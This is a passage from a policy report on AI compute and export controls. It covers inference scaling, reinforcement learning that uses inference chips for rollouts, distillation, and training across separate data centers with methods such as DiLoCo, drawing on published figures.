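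At 14 times more tokens for each factor of ten in training, that jump would take about 3,000 times more inference, so Ord's figure is reasonable if the exchange keeps working that far. The exchange often stops working sooner. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says it works only within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. In the 2023 review, only repeated sampling with a low-compute checker covered a factor of 1,000 in training, and it needed a million times more inference. Ruiloba Portilla found that models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget, and that returns diminished among models from every half-year studied. Ord also acknowledges these plateaus and expects the most capable systems to keep using a lot of compute. The example therefore seems plausible for problems whose answers can be checked automatically with little compute, but poorly supported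 for most others. Combining several techniques could extend the range, and newer models can generally use more tokens before their scores level off.

Ord also expects stolen and open weights to matter less, because whoever obtains them still has to pay for inference. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of the argument, said that inference scaling would lower their importance; the later report qualifies this with "somewhat". However, according to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. On FrontierMath, reaching about 27% took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December, at about a third of the cost. High inference costs may therefore offer protection for only a year or two.

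Ord also predicts that companies will have less need for huge single data centers, because inference can be spread across many sites. This would make chip export controls and the monitoring of large sites less effective. However, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Governments therefore still have large sites to monitor, although this growth doesn't show that inference needs such sites, since the same companies also train models.

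The conclusion about export controls holds better for some controls than for others. Limits on cluster size would be less effective if many small sites could do the useful work. Limits on the total number of chips would matter more, because each hard problem would occupy more of them. Ord notes that if each task takes 100 times more inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. Regulators would also need to look beyond measures of arithmetic speed, such as TPP, which would miss much of the growth in capacity to run agents. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold worldwide in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

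### Who controls the weights

An inference data center is only as useful as the models it can run. If the exporter keeps control of the weights and sells only access to the model, it can refuse customers, watch for misuse and cut off service. It can also limit how many tokens a customer uses on each task, which limits what the model can do. In AISI's tests, no model completed a simulated corporate network attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Customers can partly evade such a cap by splitting up their work or opening several accounts.

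How well these controls work depends on who runs the service. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to govern inference and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products, but that none was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. If the weights are stored in the exported data center, a hostile host might try to copy them. Ord's point that a thief still has to pay for inference offers little reassurance here, because the host would already have the chips.

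An operator that can run a strong open-weight model doesn't need the exporter's permission, and extra inference will still improve its results. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench scores with and without a spending cap of $0.80 per task. Removing the cap raised the success rate of DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, by 10.3 percentage points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 because it had usually finished the challenges it could solve before reaching the cap. Operators can therefore use exported capacity to get better performance from open models, although a weaker open model may never match frontier models on the hardest tasks.

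Compute is scarce for many of the companies that make open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in a year than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. More inference chips would let such companies serve more users. In *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge*, Hausenloy (2025) argued against selling H20s mainly on the grounds that they would let China run far more agents at once, even if they didn't help it build better models. The measured curves show that a country with more chips can also get better answers from the models it already has.

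The value of exported capacity also grows as models improve. With the same budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps of AISI's 32-step network attack, while Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Both are closed models, which an exporter could withhold. When open models make a similar advance, anyone who already has an inference data center can download them and get the improvement without training anything.

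## How reinforcement learning turns inference into training

Extra inference improves only the answer being generated. In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer uses the results of inference to change the model's weights, so the improvement carries over to later answers. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) gives the early example of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Much of the work in RL for language models is generating text, which a data center built for inference can do.

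### One step of the loop

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect used RL to improve a 32-billion-parameter model with chips that outside contributors ran around the world. The contributors' chips served as the generator, which wrote attempts at problems, and a central cluster served as the learner, which updated the weights.

At each step, the generator took 256 math and programming problems and wrote 16 attempts (rollouts) at each, or 4,096 in all. A checker scored an attempt 1 if the answer was right or the program passed all its tests, and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty if the attempt missed a requested length.

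A common method for choosing which attempts to reinforce, called GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version that subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The learner then runs a forward and a backward pass over the attempts and adjusts the weights to make the tokens in positive attempts more likely and those in negative attempts less likely. INTELLECT-2's learner did this in eight updates of 512 attempts each, then sent the new weights to the generator.

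If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, each one scores the average and the learner gets no signal. INTELLECT-2's generator therefore kept producing attempts until it had a full batch of problems with mixed results. In an earlier test on a 7-billion-parameter model, scores barely rose until the researchers removed problems that were too hard (solved in none of eight attempts) or too easy (solved in more than four).

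### How much of the work is inference

A model with N active parameters uses about 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to learn from it. If the learner uses every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic but a larger share of the chips' time, because reading memory slows it down. Suppose the generator reaches 8% of its chips' peak speed, a little below the 10% that ChinaTalk considers typical, and the learner reaches 40%. Dividing the operations by those speeds gives 25N for generation and 15N for learning, so generation takes about 62% of the chip time.

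Discarded attempts raise generation's share of both the arithmetic and the chip time. If the generator produces two tokens for every one used in training, those shares are 40% and 77%, respectively.

In most measured cases, generation's share of compute is higher than 62%. Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4.5 times as much compute as learning. If that ratio counted operations performed, about 13 tokens would have been generated for each one used for learning, which seems too many. The ratio more likely compares the capacity of the chips used for each task. At the speeds assumed above, that would mean about 2.7 tokens generated for each one used.

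Chinese researchers have published several other measurements. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calculates what it costs to generate a token and to train on one using rented chips. *RollArt* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports timings for the stages of RL for agents and describes a week-long run on more than 3,000 chips, which trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, a commercial product. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports further timings for a system that borrows chips from serving.

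| Setting | What the share measures | Generation's share |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, 32 billion parameters (Jaghouar and colleagues) | Compute | 82% |
| Mathematics on H800s, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters (Yan and colleagues) | Rental cost, if the learner uses every token | 77–79% |
| ROSE tests, 8 and 32 billion parameters (Gao and colleagues) | Time per step, including the agents' tools | Over 70% |
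| RollArt test on software engineering, 8 billion parameters (Gao and colleagues) | Time per step | 54% |
| RollArt production run (Gao and colleagues) | Number of chips | 83% |

Generation's 54% share of the time is low partly because starting up the software the agents work in took another 15%. Generation still took more than twice as long as learning, which took 23%. In the production run, five chips generated attempts for each one used for learning, and even that was sometimes too few, because the learning chips were idle for up to 62% of a step while they waited for attempts.

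The rental costs also suggest that the assumed speeds overstate how fast the generator runs relative to the learner. On the H800, generating a token cost about three and a half times as much as learning from it, even though generating takes a third of the arithmetic. The learner must therefore have used its chips' arithmetic units ten or eleven times as efficiently as the generator, rather than the five times assumed.

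### Reinforcement learning next to pre-training

These shares matter for export policy only if RL is a substantial part of training. DeepSeek has published enough to show how quickly it grew. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s and everything after it, apart from an extension to longer texts, took 5,000, or 0.2% as much. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company then turned the V3 base model into a reasoning model:

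- 101,000 chip-hours went on R1-Zero, a trial model that DeepSeek trained with RL.
- 5,000 went on creating example data.
- 41,000 went on training R1 itself.

The total of 147,000 chip-hours is 5.5% of V3's pre-training compute. By December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a post-training compute budget of more than 10% of its pre-training compute. Post-training is everything after pre-training, and much of it here was RL. If V3.2's pre-training used roughly as much compute as V3's, the post-training budget exceeded 266,000 chip-hours, and DeepSeek's post-training compute rose more than fiftyfold in a year.

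American developers may well use a larger share, but they generally keep their training compute private. *DeepSeek-V3.2* cites too little post-training compute as one reason open models lag behind closed ones on hard tasks.

If RL is 10% the size of pre-training and generation takes 62–82% of RL's chip time, only about 6–7% of pre-training and RL combined could move to inference chips. If RL grew to match pre-training, the share would be 31–41%. IFP's argument that inference chips had become critical for developing frontier models therefore depends heavily on how much RL a developer does.

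But the benefit isn't proportional to the compute. R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH, a standard test, rose from about 55% to 90% during a training run that used less than 4% as many chip-hours as V3's pre-training. A developer who lacked the capacity for those rollouts would have missed out on much more than 4% of the model's ability in mathematics.

How far this can go depends on how performance responds to more RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes a study that used more than 400,000 chip-hours, 100,000 of them in a single run on an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers fitted their results with an S-shaped curve:

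R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting performance, A the ceiling, C the compute used, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B how sharply the curve rises. With B equal to 1, for example, getting 90% of the possible gain takes nine times as much compute as getting half of it. The curve also fit a smaller run of 50,000 chip-hours on a model that used only some of its parameters for each token.

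Most developers may still be some way from the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the plateau usually appears only beyond the amount of compute that most RL runs use. A simpler rule, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, fitted the data about as well as a curve with a plateau. Both predicted mathematics scores reliably up to twice the compute of the runs used to fit them, but were less accurate on coding and planning. More generating capacity should therefore still help a typical developer, although these results do not justify extending the curves by a factor of 100.

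### Generating on H20s and learning on H800s

A developer can save money by using different chips for generation and learning. This is particularly attractive in China, where companies acquired H20s and, before the United States banned them, H800s. Yan and colleagues found that the H20 was 2.72 times as cost-efficient as the H800 for generation, while the H800 was 3.12 times as cost-efficient for learning. They used rental prices of $5.28 an hour for the H800 and $1.85 for the H20.

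On those figures, generating on H20s and learning on H800s costs about half as much per token as doing both on either chip. The measured gain was smaller, with the mixed system processing 1.31 to 1.50 times as much for the same budget as single-chip clusters running the best existing software. The tests covered only mathematics and models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the gain for a frontier model could be quite different.

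The same figures weaken the case for a policy that treats the H20 as a chip for inference alone. If the learner uses every token, the combined cost of generating and learning is nearly the same on H20s as on H800s, because the H20's advantage in generating roughly cancels its disadvantage in learning. If many attempts are discarded, the H20 would be cheaper. In practice, large groups of H20s lost some efficiency in learning. Yan and colleagues observe that five H20s couldn't match one H800, which they attribute to the difficulty of coordinating many chips. They treat five H20s as equal to one H800 in theory, but by the chips' specifications it takes 6.7, so part of the shortfall is due to the five H20s having less computing power.

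Tasks in which an agent takes many turns can favor the H800 over the H20. The agent has to read the results of each action, and this reading is prefill, which depends on arithmetic speed. While developing RollArt, Gao and colleagues compared six H20s with two H800s, which cost about the same in total. On a mathematics task with few turns and long reasoning, the H20s needed 49–79% of the H800s' time. On a game with many turns, the H800s were faster, needing as little as 53% of the H20s' time.

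They then kept 32 H800s as the learner and tried three generators of equal cost on a mixture of tasks. A generator of 208 H20s was the slowest, and one of 72 H800s was faster. The fastest combined 64 H800s with 24 H20s and sent each kind of task to the chip that suited it. Its steps were 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as with H800s alone and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as with H20s alone. Export limits on arithmetic speed therefore slow down RL for agents more than RL for mathematics, but they don't prevent either, since even the generator made only of H20s worked.

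The two kinds of chip sat in separate clusters, joined by a link of 200 gigabits per second. This is far slower than the connections inside a training cluster, but it is fast enough for the new weights because the learner sends them only once per step. The production run, on more than 3,000 chips, shows that separating the generator from the learner works at commercial scale. It is less informative about H20s, because Gao and colleagues do not break it down by chip type.

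### Borrowing chips from serving

An operator can run rollouts on the chips that already serve its users, without setting any aside. Companies that serve users buy enough chips for the busiest moments, and many of the chips' arithmetic units are idle the rest of the time. Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real requests on eight H800s and found that the chips used an average of 18.9% of their compute and 14.3% of their memory. This was a small test with an 8-billion-parameter model, so a large commercial fleet might be busier.

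A system called ROSE keeps the model that serves users and the model in training on the same chips. Users' requests come first, so when traffic jumps, ROSE takes memory back from the rollouts within moments and sends the unfinished ones to other chips. In tests with up to 48 training chips and 64 serving chips, ROSE raised RL throughput by 1.3 to 3.3 times compared with systems with a fixed set of chips, while still meeting speed targets for users' requests.

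*ModelLess* (2026) describes another system, RLBoost, which generates rollouts on spare production chips and on cheap rented ones that the cloud provider may reclaim at any time. When it loses chips, RLBoost moves the unfinished rollouts elsewhere. The ModelLess system itself lends a whole group of chips at a time, and reversing a loan takes seconds. *ModelLess* notes that keeping a second large model in memory, as ROSE does, leaves much less room for the KV cache of the model that serves users. ROSE's approach may therefore suit small models better than frontier ones.

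In each case the borrowed chips perform only forward passes. An inference data center abroad could serve customers during the day and produce rollouts at night without ever running training software. The serving and training clusters can be in different places. Gao and colleagues designed ROSE for data centers connected by links of 10 to 200 gigabits per second.

### Synthetic data and distillation

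A developer can also train on generated text without the RL loop. The generator produces a large set of examples, a filter keeps the good ones, and the learner trains on them later. These examples are called synthetic data, and the process is called distillation when a stronger model generates them to teach a weaker one. As in RL, inference produces the training data and a smaller amount of compute goes to training on it, but the developer doesn't have to send updated weights back to the generator.

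DeepSeek used this method to make reasoning models out of other companies' models. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a set of about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek sampled several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. It then used the set to train six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In Jaghouar and colleagues' comparison, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 69.9 on the 2024 AIME, against 78.6 for R1.

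Training the learner is a small part of this work. The examples average 5,355 tokens, and the whole set has 4.3 billion. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on it three times takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations, which 64 H20s running at 40% of their peak speed could finish in about eight days. At four bytes a token, the text takes up about 17 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick. The H20's low computing speed and the distance between sites are therefore not much of an obstacle for a developer who only wants a good small model.

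Developers also distil their own models into one another. For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek first used RL to train separate specialists in six areas, including mathematics, programming and agents that search the web. The specialists then generated training data for the final model. Models trained on this data performed only slightly worse than the specialists, and a further round of RL closed the gap. ChinaTalk describes a longer cycle, in which a reasoning model generates data that improves a base model, which then becomes a better reasoning model. DeepSeek completed at least part of this cycle with V3 and R1. It built R1 on the V3 base model, and V3's post-training used reasoning distilled from the R1 series.

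Distillation is limited because it requires an existing stronger model. It can bring a follower close to the frontier, but RL with a checker that identifies correct answers is better suited to moving beyond it.

### Counting generation as training

A rule based on training compute can include this inference. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models count the compute used to generate synthetic training data towards a model's training compute, and therefore towards the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Rollouts fit the description of synthetic training data, since the generator produces them for the learner to train on.

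Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and 6 × 10²³ for an RL learner, and that the generator produces four tokens for each one the learner uses. Generation then takes 8 × 10²³ operations. Pre-training and the learner together use 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, but generation raises the total above it, to 1.04 × 10²⁵.

Counting operations still understates how many chips the generator occupies. In this example, generation accounts for 57% of RL's arithmetic but 87% of its chip time at the speeds assumed earlier. A regulator would also have to rely on the developer's records, because a data center that generates training data runs the same kind of software as one that serves customers.

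### Limits on moving the work

The learner still has to run the backward passes, preferably on chips suited to training. At the five-to-one ratio in RollArt's production run, a job on 6,000 chips needs about 1,000 such chips. If the learner had to use H20s instead, it would need at least 6,700 of them. Controls on training chips therefore make RL more expensive but affect only a small part of the system. That part shrinks further as problems get harder and the generator discards more attempts.

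When the generator and the learner work at the same time, the learner trains on attempts that an older version of the model wrote. INTELLECT-2 used attempts from two or more steps earlier. In a preliminary test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a delay of up to four steps did no visible harm. In RollArt, however, allowing the 32-billion-parameter model's attempts to be two versions old instead of one helped at the start but slightly lengthened the time it needed to reach a high score.

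Training methods can compensate for attempts generated with older weights. GRPO compares each token's probability under the current weights with its probability under the older ones, and limits how much the difference can change the weights. DeepSeek-V3.2's training also excludes wrong attempts that the current model would have been very unlikely to write. DeepSeek found that probabilities can differ even for fresh attempts, because the inference and training programs calculate slightly different probabilities from the same weights. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the two programs may even use different parameters for the same token. DeepSeek fixed this by recording which parameters the generator used and using the same ones in training. Running the generator on a different type of chip could plausibly widen such mismatches, though the mixed systems of H20s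 and H800s trained models successfully.

Some researchers now deliberately reuse old attempts. *ReFlow* (2026) stores attempts and trains on them again, which raised throughput by up to 2.06 times on as many as 128 chips without making the model worse. If this works for larger models, a distant generator will lose less from slow communication.

The learner has to send the generator a new copy of the model's weights every step or every few steps. In INTELLECT-2, sending 62 gigabytes to all the contributors took an average of 14 minutes, at about 590 megabits per second. The learner needed about 22 minutes for a step, so it could keep working during the transfer. Sending a model as large as DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters at one byte each, would take two and a half hours at that speed, but under five minutes at 20 gigabits per second.

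The delay can be even shorter. Gao and colleagues found that more than 95% of the weights don't change between RL steps. By sending only the changes, ROSE kept transfers within 20 seconds over a 20-gigabit link for models of up to 32 billion parameters. The attempts sent in the other direction take up little space, with 4,096 attempts of 10,000 tokens each totaling about 160 megabytes. Pre-training across several sites is much harder, because each site must send out changes to its own copy of the weights.

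A developer who updates the model at home but generates the training samples abroad also exposes each new version to theft, possibly months before its release.

RL reinforces what a base model already does right some of the time. If the model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, about 82% of groups of 16 attempts will be useful, meaning they contain both right and wrong answers. The generator therefore writes about 20 attempts for each useful group. If the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 2% of groups are useful, and each one takes about 1,000 attempts. The generator's work per useful group grows about fiftyfold, while the learner's stays the same. More inference capacity can partly make up for a weak base model, but not for one that never succeeds.

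The study of RL scaling also supports this. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover that study, reports that a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the RL compute. More RL can also bring little improvement to a model that has already been trained with it. INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, which had already had a good deal of RL, and gained 2.2 points on the 2024 AIME and 0.1 on the 2025 one. It lost 1.9 points on an instruction-following test, probably because the training covered only mathematics and programming.

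A rival with plenty of inference chips therefore needs a strong base model before RL is worth much, and making one requires large-scale pre-training. But the rival can skip that pre-training by starting from a model that anyone can download. Prime Intellect used one from Alibaba's Qwen team, and DeepSeek distilled R1 into others from Alibaba and Meta.

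## Training across separate data centers

For years, developers had to put all their chips in one place to pre-train a new base model. If several smaller sites can share the job, limiting the size of each exported data center won't prevent large-scale pre-training. Whether they can share it depends mainly on how much data the sites have to exchange and how often.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

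Under data parallelism, the usual way to spread training across many chips, each group of chips processes its share of the batch on its own complete copy of the model. The backward pass gives each group a gradient, with one number per weight, and the groups average their gradients to keep the copies identical. They do this at every step, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts DeepSeek-V3's training at about 235,000 steps.

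The gradient is as large as the model, however little text a group has processed. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send one way over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If each step takes 10 seconds of computing and the chips wait for the exchange, they are idle more than 60% of the time. If the sites exchange data only once every 500 steps, the chips compute for 5,000 seconds before each 16-second wait and are idle 0.3% of the time.

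Suppose a developer trains this model on 10 trillion tokens over 200,000 steps, with a batch of 50 million tokens per step. That batch size is realistic, since *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports 46.1 million tokens per step for a large open model. About 7,600 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit speed could do the computation in 23 days. Exchanging gradients at every step would add 37 days of waiting, but exchanging every 500 steps would add less than two hours.

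Real systems wait less than this because they send the gradients for some layers while the chips are still working on others, but they still need very fast links. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of ordinary training across sites. To spend 95% of their time computing, the sites needed links that carried about 324 gigabits a second for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, and 687 for DeepSeek-V3.

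### The DiLoCo algorithm

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, makes the exchanges rarer by letting the copies of the model drift apart for a while. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a repeating round:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps in the ordinary way, without contacting the others. H was 500 in the main experiment.
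3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, which gives the accumulated change.
4. The sites average their accumulated changes.
5. An "outer" update applies this average to the starting weights. It also has momentum, meaning that it carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the result, and the next round begins.

With M sites, starting weights θ and weights θₘ at site m after local training, the exchange calculates

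Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

and the outer update uses Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient. If a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites change it to 0.90 and 0.94, the changes are 0.10 and 0.06 and the average is 0.08. Simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. If earlier rounds also lowered it, momentum takes it lower still. Douillard and colleagues found that momentum worked much better than simple averaging.

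Only the traffic between sites shrinks. Inside each site, the chips may still split up a single copy of the model and exchange intermediate results many times per step, so every site needs fast internal links.

The copies may drift so far apart that their average is worse than a model trained in one place. This was a small problem in the 2023 experiments, though the models were tiny. The experiments measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02 with eight sites and a 150-million-parameter model. With the same compute, ordinary training reached 15.30 using large batches and 14.72 using smaller batches and eight times as many updates, which took eight times as long. When the sites synchronized every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, DiLoCo's perplexity rose by 2.9%.

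### Later versions

The original method still sends the whole model's changes at once, while the chips wait. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) has the sites exchange a few layers at a time and keep computing during the transfer. It also cuts each number sent to 4 bits, which would shrink the 200-gigabyte exchange to 50 gigabytes. In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, sites could spend 95% of their time computing with links of 1 to 5 gigabits a second, compared with 100 to 300 gigabits a second for ordinary training.

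*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) describes SparseLoCo, which compresses the exchange much further. In the largest training run over the internet so far, it sends only 64 of every 4,096 parameter changes, using 2 bits for each change and 12 bits for its position. That averages 0.22 bits per parameter, so the exchange for a 100-billion-parameter model would be 2.7 gigabytes. Each site stores the changes it left out and adds a portion of them to the next round.

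In both methods, all sites still start each round together, so one slow or broken site can delay the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this constraint. A central program running on ordinary processors collects changes to the model from whichever sites are ready, combines them with more weight given to sites that have processed more text, and sends back the result. A site that fails can rejoin later.

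In a simulated system of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a chip failed about every 26 seconds. Ordinary training that could continue on the remaining chips did useful work 58% of the time, compared with 88% for training split into eight decoupled groups. A 5-billion-parameter model trained under these conditions averaged 69.8 on text tests, almost the same as with ordinary training. The real experiments used thousands of chips at most, so the result for a million chips depends on the simulation.

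The decoupled method also worked when half the groups used a different generation of Google's chips and the slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest. To get good results, the central program had to wait briefly for more groups to report, which raised the average score on image tests from 25.7 to 37.0. Outside simulations, Google DeepMind (2026) used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second.

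### How much efficiency is lost

Charles and colleagues made the most systematic comparison of DiLoCo with ordinary training. They used the same number of training tokens for both methods, 20 per parameter for nearly all the models, and had DiLoCo exchange changes every 30 steps. The table shows how much DiLoCo raised the loss (the model's prediction error) compared with ordinary training.

| Parameters | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
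|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.2% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty falls as models grow and rises with the number of sites. With two sites, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training for models with 2.4 billion parameters or more. With four sites, the penalty stopped falling between 4 and 10 billion parameters, perhaps because Charles and colleagues predicted the best settings for those two sizes instead of searching for them.

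Closing even a small gap in loss can take a lot of compute. In the paper's results for ordinary training, loss is proportional to N^−0.0953 for a model with N parameters. Compute grows with N², since larger models are also trained on more tokens. On that basis, four sites would need about 6% more compute to match ordinary training at 10 billion parameters, and eight sites would need about 25% more at 2.4 billion.

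Epoch AI draws a more pessimistic estimate from the same study, that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one site. That extrapolation goes far beyond the tests, but it suggests that a developer should prefer a few large sites to many small ones.

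There is still little evidence at the scale of frontier models. The 10-billion-parameter test used about 1.2 × 10²² operations, roughly one forty-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model. Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight groups, matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion parameters, which is encouraging but doesn't extend the evidence to larger models.

### The largest runs so far

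The table lists large training runs that spanned separate buildings or sites, followed by two other runs for scale. The operation counts for the internet runs and Marin are calculated with the 6ND rule, and those for Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Sites and hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet, up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
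| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet, average of 17 groups of at least 8 B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Google DeepMind test (2026) | 12 billion | – | Four US regions | – |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | – | – | Several nearby Google buildings | 5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ |
| *For scale:* Marin 535B (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | – | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
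| *For scale:* Grok 4 (2025) | – | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ |

Covenant-72B's training used about a fifth as many operations as Marin's and a thousandth as many as Grok 4's. The newest frontier models have probably used more than Grok 4, so the gap is likely wider. Epoch AI found that the compute used in internet-wide training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. But from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, the largest run grew only eightfold in about 15 months, or roughly fivefold a year, which is no faster than the frontier.

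*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) shows that compression works on a fairly large model. It reports that each group computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. The figure for INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, was 82%.

The connections may have been faster than the reported limit suggests. Lidin and colleagues say that no node exceeded 500 megabits a second for downloads. But each group's compressed changes come to about 2 gigabytes, and downloading the changes from 19 other groups in 70 seconds takes more than 4 gigabits a second. The limit therefore probably applied to each chip, not to each group of eight. A data center could easily get a 4-gigabit connection, but few homes could.

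On standard tests, Covenant-72B was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (67.1 against 65.6), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate how the slow links affected quality, but it does make a severe loss unlikely.

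### Linked campuses, exported sites and volunteers

People use "distributed" and "decentralized" training for several arrangements. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes calling a run distributed if one organisation coordinates several distant sites, and decentralised if a community contributes the computing power without a central coordinator. For export policy, it helps to divide distributed runs further, because a large technology company with its own fiber network is in a very different position from a tenant renting a few data centers abroad.

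When a company trains a model across its own campuses, the motive is usually electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that five gigawatts is hard to supply in one place, even in the United States. Google split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

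With enough fiber, a company can train across data centers without DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a hypothetical ten-gigawatt training run at 23 sites, joined by a 4,800-kilometer network. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites exchange full gradients at every step, about every five seconds. To finish each exchange in a quarter of a second, neighboring sites need links of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. The signal's travel time accounts for only 24 milliseconds of each exchange.

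Epoch AI estimates that the network linking the data centers would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build them. At worst, a 100-day training run would take five days longer. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one, because a network adds points of failure, permits and engineering work.

These companies already have frontier-scale computing power, so linking campuses mostly affects where they build. It would matter more for export policy if an American company built several linked campuses abroad and lost control of them.

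For policies that limit the size of each data center, the most important case is a developer training across a few exported sites. The developer might rent or own four inference data centers, each too small for a large pre-training run but equipped with thousands of good chips, professional staff and a fast commercial connection. With only four sites, the efficiency penalty should be small.

The 7,600-chip run described earlier could be split across four sites with 1,900 H100s each. If the sites exchanged updates every 30 steps, as in the scaling study, each would compute for five minutes between exchanges. Sending 200 gigabytes would take 16 seconds on a 100-gigabit-per-second link, and the streaming method could do most of that while the chips keep computing. If the 6% penalty measured at 10 billion parameters also held at 100 billion, the 23-day run would take about a day and a half longer.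 This is an extrapolation, but even a 25% penalty would add only about six days.

The sites don't need identical chips. A developer could combine chips that it acquired in different years or under different export rules, as long as it gave the slower sites less work. The sites must share an operator or tenant, or have owners willing to cooperate. To seize several sites for one training run, a host government would need to control all of them at once.

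The main obstacle to training over the internet on volunteers' computers is finding enough computing power. Epoch AI's comparison is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers. At its peak, Folding@home performed 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the amount used to train the frontier models of 2023 and 2024. A network with as much money invested in it as Bitcoin's might reach 3 × 10²⁷ operations, but the owners of its computers would need a reason to take part comparable to that of Bitcoin miners.

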